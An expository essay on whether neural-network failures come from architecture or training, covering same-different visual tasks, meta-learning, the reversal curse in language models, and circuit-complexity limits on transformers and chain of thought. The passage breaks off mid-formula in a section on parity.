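When a model's weights lack an ability, training the same architecture differently can sometimes produce it, though a fairer test cannot. People easily forget this after a careful search finds no flaws in the test, because the architecture then seems the only thing left to blame. Several vision experts reasoned this way about a task that ducklings can do.

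### Same or different?

For most of the 2010s, the leading image-recognition programs were *convolutional networks*. Their filters slide across a picture and respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers combine the responses over larger regions. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, asked whether such networks can learn relations, such as whether two squiggly outlines have the same shape.

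Researchers trained nine small networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of 23 visual problems. The networks learned many problems about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They did worse on problems about sameness. In the hardest of these, two shapes belong together if one is the mirror image of the other across the line halfway between them. People worked this out from about six examples on average, while the best network was still close to chance after a million examples.

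A second experiment used the same pictures for both kinds of question. Each picture showed two small patterns of black and white squares, and a network had to learn either how they were arranged (side by side or one above the other) or whether they were identical. It learned the arrangement quickly in every run. When it had to learn whether the patterns were identical, some runs stayed at chance through 20 million pictures, and more than half did when the pictures were large enough. Making the patterns larger did not make the task harder to learn.

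Ricci and colleagues suggested why. A filter with a positive and a negative region can subtract one pattern from the other, and a result of zero means that they match. But each such filter works for only one arrangement of the two patterns, and a larger picture allows many more arrangements. The researchers concluded that such problems can quickly exceed what a feedforward network, one without feedback loops, can represent. That would be an expressivity limit, but the evidence for it all came from training runs.

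### Firestone's verdict

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, a longer paper from the same year, the three researchers wrote of the networks' "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations". Firestone, who had shown that many differences between people and machines come from unfair tests, checked whether this test was unfair too. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limits would not help, and the researchers had already ruled out blurred vision as the cause. People and networks chose between the same two answers. Nobody had tailored the pictures to people; pigeons, ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was deep and compared the networks to Nim, the chimpanzee who never mastered sign language.

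He applied the verdict only to "these machine-learning implementations" and thought another test could conceivably reveal the ability. A footnote mentions a different architecture that had solved the problems, by what he considered inefficient brute force.

These hedges leave out the possibility that mattered most, which is that different training could have produced the ability. Firestone excluded only explanations in which a network has an ability without showing it. Excluding them is good evidence that these networks' weights did not contain the ability. It can't show that all other training would also have failed to produce it, because every such test examines weights that came from one kind of training.

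Firestone's article describes a failure that different training removed. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", which looked like a basic difference from human vision. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which texture was useless as a clue, and these networks labeled the cat "cat".

Yet the claim about sameness grew stronger. According to Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021), Firestone and the cognitive scientist Guillermo Puebla thought that convolutional networks lacked a fundamental reasoning ability, which more data or cleverer training could not supply. This is the journalist's paraphrase, but Puebla also said in his own words that the networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Two other researchers in the article were more cautious. Christina Funke warned against claiming that convolutional networks in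 general cannot learn the concept. Adam Santoro of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, pointed out that neural networks can in principle approximate any function, so the researcher's job is to find the conditions under which they learn it. (The theorem he had in mind assumes a network as large as necessary, so it does not settle what a particular small one can do.)

### Success on familiar shapes

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a 50-layer convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs and trained it on the same 23 problems. It reached high accuracy on every problem with only 28,000 training pictures. They also objected to comparing a person's six examples with a network's million, since people come to the test with a lifetime of visual experience.

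However, the same program drew both their training and their test pictures. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, therefore made nine new sets of pictures that followed the same rule but looked different, with features such as filled shapes, thicker outlines and arrows. They measured the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen "same" picture higher for sameness than a randomly chosen "different" one, so guessing scores 0.5. After training on squiggles, the 50-layer network scored above 0.9 on new squiggles and at least 0.8 on similar outlines, but 0.7 or less on arrows, filled shapes, coloured outlines and angular lines.

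Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on every set except the one used in the test. This raised the scores, but the networks still did badly on the angular lines. Next, they trained the networks on all ten sets, added a second task about position, and tested on four further sets. The shapes in one of these differed from the familiar angular lines only by an extra horizontal stroke, yet the networks tended to classify different shapes as the same. Even networks that received the two shapes as separate images did not generalise to every set. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the relation was beyond current convolutional networks, and that a solution might need some sort of symbolic machinery.

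Puebla and Bowers (2023) followed this up with newer designs in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*. They trained six networks on the squiggles, most with extra mechanisms for attention or memory, and none did well on all 14 sets of pictures.

Puebla and Bowers varied the pictures, the tasks and the architectures, so their case is much stronger than a single failed test. But in all these experiments the networks learned in the ordinary way, by reducing their errors on the training pictures.

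Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, examined the effect of what a network learns beforehand. They compared a 50-layer convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer on. Some of the networks had first learned to match 400 million images with their captions. All the networks then trained on 6,400 pictures of same and different objects.

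Neither architecture learned to compare squiggles without earlier training. After earlier training, the transformer learned the task from squiggles and then averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, none of which it had seen while learning the task. The convolutional network averaged 84% after training on squiggles and 89% after training on characters, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The transformer also got 80% to 90% right on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of an object never match pixel for pixel.

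When the last 6,400 pictures were photographs, the same transformer was perfect on new photographs and no better than chance on squiggles. Photographs of different objects usually differ in colour and texture, so a network can sort them without comparing shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues found other signs that transformers tend to rely on colour and texture when these are available. Someone who had tested only the transformer trained on photographs might well have concluded that transformers cannot compare shapes.

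### The same pictures and a different loss

These results don't show whether the small networks from 2018 could have learned the relation, since the successful ones were larger and had been trained on far more pictures. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, reused the original designs with two, four and six convolutional layers. They used ten sets of pictures (the squiggles and the nine sets from Puebla and Bowers) and changed only the learning algorithm.

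Call each set a task t, and let Lₜ be the network's error, or loss, on that task. Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights φ that makes the total loss small:

L = Σₜ Lₜ(φ).

*Meta-learning* trains a network to be good at learning. The version that Gupta and colleagues used, called MAML, looks for starting weights θ that make a different total small:

L = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

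The gradient ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss on task t fastest. An ordinary training step on task t subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights, with the multiple set by the learning rate α. The first formula measures the loss with the current weights, and the second measures each task's loss after one such step on that task.

In each round, a copy of the network takes this step on four to ten labelled pictures from one set. It then classifies three other pictures from that set, and the algorithm adjusts the starting weights so that the same training would lead to fewer mistakes on those three. Because the loss comes from pictures the copy has not trained on, it can be reduced by becoming more sensitive to whether the shapes match, but not by memorising the training pictures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain their results.

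The ordinary and meta-learning networks learned from the same pictures, taken from 1,000 rounds generated for each of the ten sets. For the ordinary networks, the pictures from these rounds were pooled. These networks scored almost exactly 50% on new pictures from the sets they had trained on, with a few exceptions, such as a two-layer network that reached 99% on shapes with scrambled parts. With meta-learning, the two-layer network still scored near chance on most sets, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten.

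Gupta and colleagues then left one set out of training at a time and tested the six-layer network on that set. Accuracy was about 95% on seven of the ten sets and lower on arrows, angular lines and scrambled shapes. The network did worst on the angular lines but still consistently beat chance, while much larger networks had performed at chance on them in Puebla and Bowers' experiments.

This comparison has some gaps. Gupta and colleagues do not report how an ordinary six-layer network does on a set of pictures it was not trained on, although one that performs at chance on familiar shapes is unlikely to do better on new ones. Their network also seems to have been trained on a few labelled pictures from the new set before each test, which was not possible for Puebla and Bowers' networks. The problem that a network still failed to learn after a million examples involved mirror images, whereas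 matching shapes in Gupta and colleagues' pictures differ only in position.

One set of working weights refutes the claim that a small convolutional network cannot judge sameness across different kinds of shape. The failure came from how the networks were trained, and this was already true in 2018, because Finn and colleagues had published the MAML training algorithm the year before. Puebla and Bowers could reply that someone who understands sameness can apply it to any two shapes, including angular lines. The small networks still fall short of that standard. But changing only the algorithm improved them so much that it would be rash to blame the architecture for the remaining errors.

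### Learning to "jump twice"

A similar argument about language has gone on for longer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John". They called this property of thought *systematicity*. We should expect it if the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules. A neural network may learn to handle both sentences, but it could just as easily learn only one.

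Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation of systematicity, though people often cite their argument as a prediction that neural networks will fail. They accepted that a network could be systematic if it implemented a system of rules and symbols, but argued that the rules would then explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware running them. A network that succeeds after suitable training therefore doesn't refute their argument by itself.

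Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this question in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions they call for, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got over 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the full range of commands for the other verbs, but on "jump" only as a single word. On new commands such as "jump twice", even the best network was right about 1% of the time. It had learned what "twice" does to "walk" and "look", but could not apply it to a verb that had appeared only alone in its training.

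In 2023 the same two researchers reported success in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. In each round, the network received example instructions with their meanings and had to interpret new combinations of the same words. Memorising the meanings didn't help because they changed every round, so the network had to work them out from the examples. On a task with made-up words and coloured circles, it did about as well as people, who got roughly 80% right, and it made very few mistakes on the "jump" test.

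This experiment changed more than Gupta and colleagues' did. Lake and Baroni replaced the recurrent networks with a transformer and gave it examples to use while it answered, whereas the old networks had to store the meaning of "jump" in their weights. They also built the training data to give practice in exactly the skill that was missing. The transformer was probably not essential, since Lake's recurrent networks had passed the "jump" test in 2019 with meta-learning, though he had to add a memory for the examples. The evidence that training was the obstacle is good, but less clear-cut than for the shapes.

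Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their network does not automatically generalise in ways it has not practised. For example, it failed when the answer had to be longer than any in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) disputes that the original challenge has been met. It argues that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow form of meta-learning, and that no network has yet learned to combine ideas as people do.

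Later tests partly support each side. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) applied the same kind of training to geometric puzzles, in which a network sees shapes shifted or rotated and must work out new combinations of these changes. A transformer with 5.7 million weights learned to do this and outperformed much larger general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. The method therefore works outside language as well. But this network, too, had practised on many puzzles of the same type.

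### Practice and ordinary experience

Both successes came from training that researchers had designed around the missing skill, but part of the original puzzle was how people and animals manage without such training. Tartaglini and colleagues note that infants under a year old can learn to tell same from different with fewer than ten examples, and Ricci and colleagues mention newborn ducklings that learned it from one.

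The lifetime of seeing that Funke and colleagues point to might explain the adults' advantage, and perhaps some of the infants', but a newborn duckling has seen almost nothing. It presumably inherits a brain ready to learn this relation. Meta-learning could roughly substitute for that inheritance, since it also produces a starting point from which a few examples are enough. If so, comparing an untrained network with a duckling is unfair, but the comparison still shows how much a learner needs before it can learn from so few examples.

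Training that was not designed for these tasks also seems to help. Tartaglini and colleagues' best network had already been trained on ordinary captioned images, which prepared it to then learn sameness from 6,400 pictures. They suggest that captions with phrases such as "two of" may have helped, or that the number and variety of the images may have.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues used SCAN to test a language model that OpenAI had trained to write code. Their prompt contained 14 worked examples showing how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model got at least 99% right, even on commands that required long sequences of actions. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it got only 16% right. Its weights were clearly good enough to combine the words, although the prompt supplied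 the method for breaking up the commands, and SCAN may have been in the model's training data.

In *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* (2024), Kazuki Irie and Brenden Lake explain such results by suggesting that a network needs both an incentive to acquire a skill and opportunities to practise it. Predicting the next word of very varied texts may provide some of each. They leave open whether a child's environment also provides these.

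A developer doesn't need to answer that question, because she can add the training herself, but she has to know in advance which skill is missing. If a network needs separate training on each kind of combination, its users will keep finding kinds that nobody thought to include.

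## The reversal curse

A language model can need separate training for each direction of a single fact. It may learn from its training text that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film and still be unable to say who directed it. Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*.

### Invented directors and real celebrities

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictional people, so the model could not already have known the facts. The name always came first for 30 of these people, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, and the test questions used new wordings.

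| Order in the training text | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, because reproducing a description word for word is harder than reproducing a name. The scoring doesn't explain the zeros. Some models that answer grammar questions badly still give the right sentence the higher probability, but here, given the description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the same data.

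The failure occurred in GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Adding more data did not help, and neither did adding facts about other people in both orders, which might have taught the models that such statements can be reversed.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, answering, for example, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs it got right, they then gave it the parent and asked for the child. It named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Since GPT-4 had named the parent in every one of these pairs, the 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%.

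OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure. But Meta's Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. This is probably because people write about Tom Cruise and mention his mother far more often than they write about her and mention him.

Models can reverse a statement when it is in their prompt. Given the fact and three worked examples, the GPT-3 models reversed it 97% to 100% of the time, though *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) finds that small models can fail even here. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that models can generalise better from the prompt. They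 also found a remedy, which is to give a model a text in its prompt and add the inferences it draws, such as the reversed statement, to the fine-tuning data.

### What next-token training rewards

The training objective explains much of this. For the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the quantity that training raises is

log P(Daphne Barrington) + log P(is the director of | Daphne Barrington) + log P(A Journey Through Time | Daphne Barrington is the director of).

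The last term rewards the model for producing the film after the name, and the first rewards it for producing the name at the start of the sentence, before the film has appeared. No term rewards it for producing the name after the film, however often the sentence is repeated. Storing the director with the film as well would be sensible, but Berglund and colleagues describe the training step as "myopic", meaning that it improves only the current prediction.

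The weights do contain the fact in a usable form. By Bayes' rule,

P(name | film) ∝ P(name) × P(film | name),

so a program could ask the model about every candidate in turn and pick the name that makes the film most probable. The model does not carry out this search when someone simply asks who the director was.

Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance*, without experiments, that next-token training favours neither direction in general, because the objective treats a body of text the same way forwards and backwards. What a model can recall would then depend on the order in which people wrote things down.

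In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Since the same kind of network can store both directions, the reversal curse looks like a training gap, one of the five sources of failure. Golovneva and colleagues think that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not close the gap because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

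### Prediction, gradient descent or storage?

Researchers disagree about why models learn a fact in only one direction. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to left-to-right prediction. In their tests, GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the paper's second result is better evidence. Llama gained about 70 percentage points when they changed how they fine-tuned it.

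*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how gradient descent changes a model's weights. In a simplified one-layer transformer, training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but leaves the weight from B to A unchanged. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

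Wang and Sun (2025) offer a third diagnosis in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They conjecture that the curse arises because a transformer's representations of a concept are inconsistent and entangled with those of other concepts. If the network represents Alice differently as the subject of a question and as its answer, what it learns about her in one role may not carry over to the other. They built a network of a different design that learned to reverse facts without reversed data or access to later text.

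These explanations are compatible, because the objective determines which predictions count, gradient descent determines how the weights change, and the result is some form of storage. But they point to different remedies, and there is evidence that the objective alone is not enough. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, studied models that learn by restoring hidden words. Such a model is trained to fill the gap in "___ is B", but the reverse question is "B is ___", with the gap on the other side.

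Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences in one order only. Models trained to restore hidden words answered 34% to 56% of the reverse questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while next-token models answered none. The result also depended heavily on how the network represents word order. On sequences of ten tokens, a network that adds position information to each token scored 11.5% on reverse questions. Two designs in which position affects only attention scored 43.1% and 99.8%. In these designs, what the network learns about B as a clue to A is the same wherever B appears in the sequence. All three networks had the same training objective, so the objective cannot fully explain the result.

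### Two couples and a weight matrix

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the curse is a fundamental limit of next-token models, a conclusion they say much earlier work suggests. They start with a one-layer transformer simple enough to analyse exactly.

Suppose the network learns that Alice's husband is Bob and that Carol's husband is Dave. Its weights form a table with a column for each word it can read and a row for each name it can answer with. To answer a question, the network adds the person's column to the relation's column and picks the name with the highest total. Ma and colleagues assume that opposite relations have opposite representations, so for "wife of" the network subtracts the "husband of" column instead of adding it.

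Many tables would give the right answers in training. Gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure of a matrix's size that is lower when the same pattern repeats throughout the matrix. For two couples, their equations give these weights, scaled so that a right answer has to win by 12:

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave | husband of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
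| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dave | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The network gives Bob a score of 7 + 2 = 9 when asked for Alice's husband, and everyone else gets −3. When it is asked for Bob's wife, Alice and Carol each get 0 + 2 = 2, and Bob and Dave each get −2. These scores separate the women from the men but don't identify Bob's wife, because the four weights that lead from husbands to wives are all zero.

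Now add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" for all four people. They say nothing about who is married to whom. The "name of" column is zero by assumption, and the other weights become, in round numbers:

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dave | husband of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12 | 0 | −2 | −7 | −12 |
| Carol | 0 | 12 | −7 | −2 | −12 |
| Bob | 0 | −12 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| Dave | −12 | 0 | −2 | 10 | 12 |

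When the network is asked who Bob's wife is, Alice now scores −2 + 12 = 10 and Carol scores −7 + 12 = 5. The network answers correctly, although it was never trained on a statement of who Bob's wife is.

To see why, look only at what separates one couple from the other. Let g be the advantage that a husband's name gives his own wife over the other wife, and measure the other advantages in the same way, with 12 points as one unit. The first column is for reading a wife's name and the second for reading a husband's, and the top row is for answering with a wife's name and the bottom row with a husband's. With a semicolon between the rows, the advantages are

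[0 g; 1 0] for the forward facts alone, and [1 g; 1 1] with the added statements.

The nuclear norms of these small matrices, for g between 0 and 1, are

1 + g and √(4 + (1 − g)²).

With the forward facts alone, raising g only increases the matrix's norm, so g stays at zero. With the added statements, raising g from 0 to 1 lowers the norm from 2.24 to 2 because the matrix's entries all become equal. The rest of the full matrix pushes g back down, and it settles at about 0.44, which is Alice's lead over Carol of 5 points out of 12.

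The proof assumes that the network has one layer, attends equally to the person and the relation, and trains long enough to approach its limit. It also assumes that the problem of finding the smallest matrix has a single solution. The most generous assumption is that "wife of" is represented as the exact opposite of "husband of". Word representations often have roughly this structure, so a pretrained model may come close to it. But a network that satisfies the assumption already has the inverse relation built in, and only has to learn which people belong together.

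### Half the wives in a larger model

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on 100 couples, made by pairing ordinary names at random. Plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" failed here. A model trained on them never learned who the wives were, and it often gave "Bob" as the name of Bob's wife.

A different wording, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", worked. With this sentence, the statement that Bob's name is Bob, and six copies of each forward fact, accuracy on "The wife of Bob is?" rose from near zero to about 50%. A test with parents and children gave a similar result. Random guessing among the 100 wives would be right 1% of the time, so the model had learned most of the answers it got right.

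However, unlike the plain sentence, this one indirectly includes the reversed question. A model that works out that "Alice's husband" is Bob is practising the answer "Alice" to a question about Bob's wife, even though Ma and colleagues never trained it on a reversed fact.

The 50% accuracy, measured on two-token names, also depends on favourable conditions. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training.

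Still, an ordinary next-token model learned to answer questions in a direction that its training text never stated outright. Only the data was changed, not the objective or the architecture. Such a model therefore does not need to see each fact written in both directions.

### One fact, two entries

A model that answers reversed questions may have learned that facts can be reversed, or it may have stored the other direction as a second fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to tell which, using two kinds of training that hide words. In the first, a masked language model fills the gaps in a sentence using the words on both sides. In the second, a decoder-only model, the usual kind that reads from left to right, gets a copy of the sentence with gaps and learns to write out the full sentence. If the first of two names is hidden, the model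 has to write it after reading the second.

The training data included most facts in both directions, to show that the relations are reversible. The tests used other facts, which had appeared only forwards.

| Data | Masked language model | Decoder-only model with gapped copies | Either model, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
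| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored near 0%, even on the symbols, where training included all but 200 of the 40,000 possible sequences. Thousands of facts stated in both directions did not teach the model to reverse a new one. The first two columns can't be compared fairly on the nonsense words and celebrities, because the masked model was BERT, with 340 million weights, and the other was Google's Gemma, with 4 billion.

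In the version shown in the last column, the models still read the first name in every sentence and had to restore other words, but they never had to produce the first name. Repairing the curse therefore requires practice at producing that particular name from the rest of the sentence, and seeing both sides of a gap is not enough.

Another experiment supports the same point in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model without ever hiding the second name. When they then asked it to complete the sentence it had read throughout training, it got 0% right.

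The successful models had learned the direction of the relation as well as the association between the two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they did not answer "femp" when asked to complete "glon are more dangerous than ___". Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that one could call this generalisation.

For 20 facts, they then compared each network's internal activity at the point where it answers the forward question with its activity where it answers the reverse one. If both answers came from a single record of the fact, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts. The two states were far apart, and in the masked model they were about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts. But the network is about to produce a different name in each case, so we should expect some distance even if both answers draw on a shared record.

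A network could also store a fact and its reverse far apart but link them by a consistent step. In many networks, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore subtracted the state for each reversed fact from the state for the original, and trained a linear probe to recognise the resulting step. In the decoder-only model, the probe could not distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same first name.

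The paper interprets this as a sign of separate entries, but a linear probe would miss a more complicated rule for reversing facts. The distances also suggest that the decoder-only model groups its facts by the first name, whereas the probe suggests that the masked model does. The drop to 0% is much stronger evidence than either test because it comes from changing the training and measuring the effect on behaviour.

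A fact can still need two entries, even though Jeon and colleagues found that their models reuse the same stored evidence in both orders. In their model, "___ is B" and "B is ___" share the weight for producing A from B, but producing B from A depends on another weight.

People also find some things harder backwards, such as the alphabet, but someone who learns that a person directed a film can usually name the director when the film comes up. The data-based repairs add training data for every fact: a reversed copy, a copy with a gap in place of the name that came first, or a sentence about the wife of Alice's husband. A developer can automate this, and users may never notice the difference. To find out whether a repaired model has learned to reverse facts in general, a tester would have to teach it a new fact in only one direction, using ordinary next-token training, and then ask for it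 in the other.

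## What a transformer provably cannot compute, and what it merely fails to learn

Extra training data can repair the reversal curse because some setting of the weights lets the model answer questions in both directions. For other tasks, mathematicians can sometimes prove that no setting would work, however good the data. Their best-known results about transformers compare a forward pass with a circuit of logic gates.

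### Circuits of constant depth

A logic circuit passes a string of bits through gates, the last of which outputs the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, so a single threshold gate can compute whether most of the bits in a string are ones. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from the input to the answer. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

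The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at a depth that stays constant as the input gets longer. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could store the right answer to every possible input, and the class would contain every problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰ in one forward pass. Proofs of this kind analyze one layer at a time. An attention step compares numbers and averages over up to n positions, and a small network then processes the result. Threshold circuits can do all of this in a fixed number of levels. If one layer takes c levels, a transformer with L layers takes cL, regardless of input length.

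A second class, *NC¹*, contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of n. It includes everything in TC⁰. Tracking five objects through n shuffles is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, in the sense that if TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through every number of shuffles in one pass.

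Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem is about inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve the excluded problems when the input is short, and the small transformers that learned to track five objects through about 100 shuffles are an example. The proof doesn't give a length at which any particular model has to fail.

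It also assumes that the number of layers stays fixed. An engineer who adds layers for longer inputs is outside its scope.

The third premise is that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, about log n bits. For a million tokens that is roughly 20 bits, while real networks typically use 16 or 32. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode the whole input, and earlier researchers proved that such transformers can carry out any computation. The premise is fairly safe, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit on what transformers can compute to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

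A stricter premise is that precision stays at 16 bits while the input grows without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers then fall into AC⁰, the class for constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. Such circuits cannot tell whether most of the bits in a string are ones. Taken literally, this would mean that no real transformer can take a majority vote. That limit matters little in practice for inputs of ordinary length, which is a good reason not to read too much into the theorem about TC⁰ either.

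The theorem covers only whether a transformer can answer every input correctly in a single pass. A transformer might still answer most inputs correctly, and the theorem does not apply to one that reads its own earlier output.

### How writing lifts the limit

A model that writes down the order of the five objects after every shuffle only has to apply one shuffle per pass. Over n passes, the same network performs a calculation n times as deep as a single pass.

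Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, generalised this to other problems. They showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what it wrote.

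| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can then do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as five shuffled objects |
| About n² | Also tell whether one-way links lead from one point of a network to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

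Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing out intermediate steps lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic that they probably cannot solve otherwise. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) proved that these steps help even at constant numerical precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

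Some limits remain. An ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps in time that grows roughly as t² + n², so a transformer that writes about n tokens cannot solve a problem that takes a computer much longer than n². Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is also no point at which further steps stop adding power. If CoT(r(n)) stands for the problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps, then

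CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for every reasonable r(n) of at least n and every ε > 0. The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. For example, some problems are out of reach for every transformer that writes about n steps but not for one that writes about n^1.1. This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the one about shuffles.

These results all concern whether suitable weights exist. The constructions use idealised attention and weights chosen by hand, and training may never produce weights like these.

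### Loops and extra layers

Looped transformers, such as the model by Geiping and colleagues, can also gain depth by repeating some of their layers, without writing out intermediate steps.

Looping can take far fewer steps than writing out text. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, whereas a model that writes out every arrangement has to write 1,000 or a million of them. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that transformers can do with the same number of written steps. When the number of loops and the number of written steps both grow only with log n, loops can do strictly more, though this presumably rests on the same kind of conjecture as before. A network without loops could get the same benefit if its number of layers grew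 with log n.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar single-pass limit. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which lets developers train it on huge amounts of data but also makes each pass shallow. If Merrill and Sabharwal are right, a successor to the transformer could escape the limit only by giving up some of this parallelism, and with it some speed.

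### Parity

A limit on what transformers can compute can disappear when a proof's premises change, while the task remains hard to learn. One example is parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that constant-depth transformers cannot recognise it. But Merrill and Sabharwal point out that Hahn's proof was for hard attention, in which a position draws only on the positions with the highest score. Working models use soft attention, which mixes information from all positions.

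Parity is easy for threshold circuits. Let Tₖ be 1 if the string has at least k ones, and 0 otherwise. Then

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

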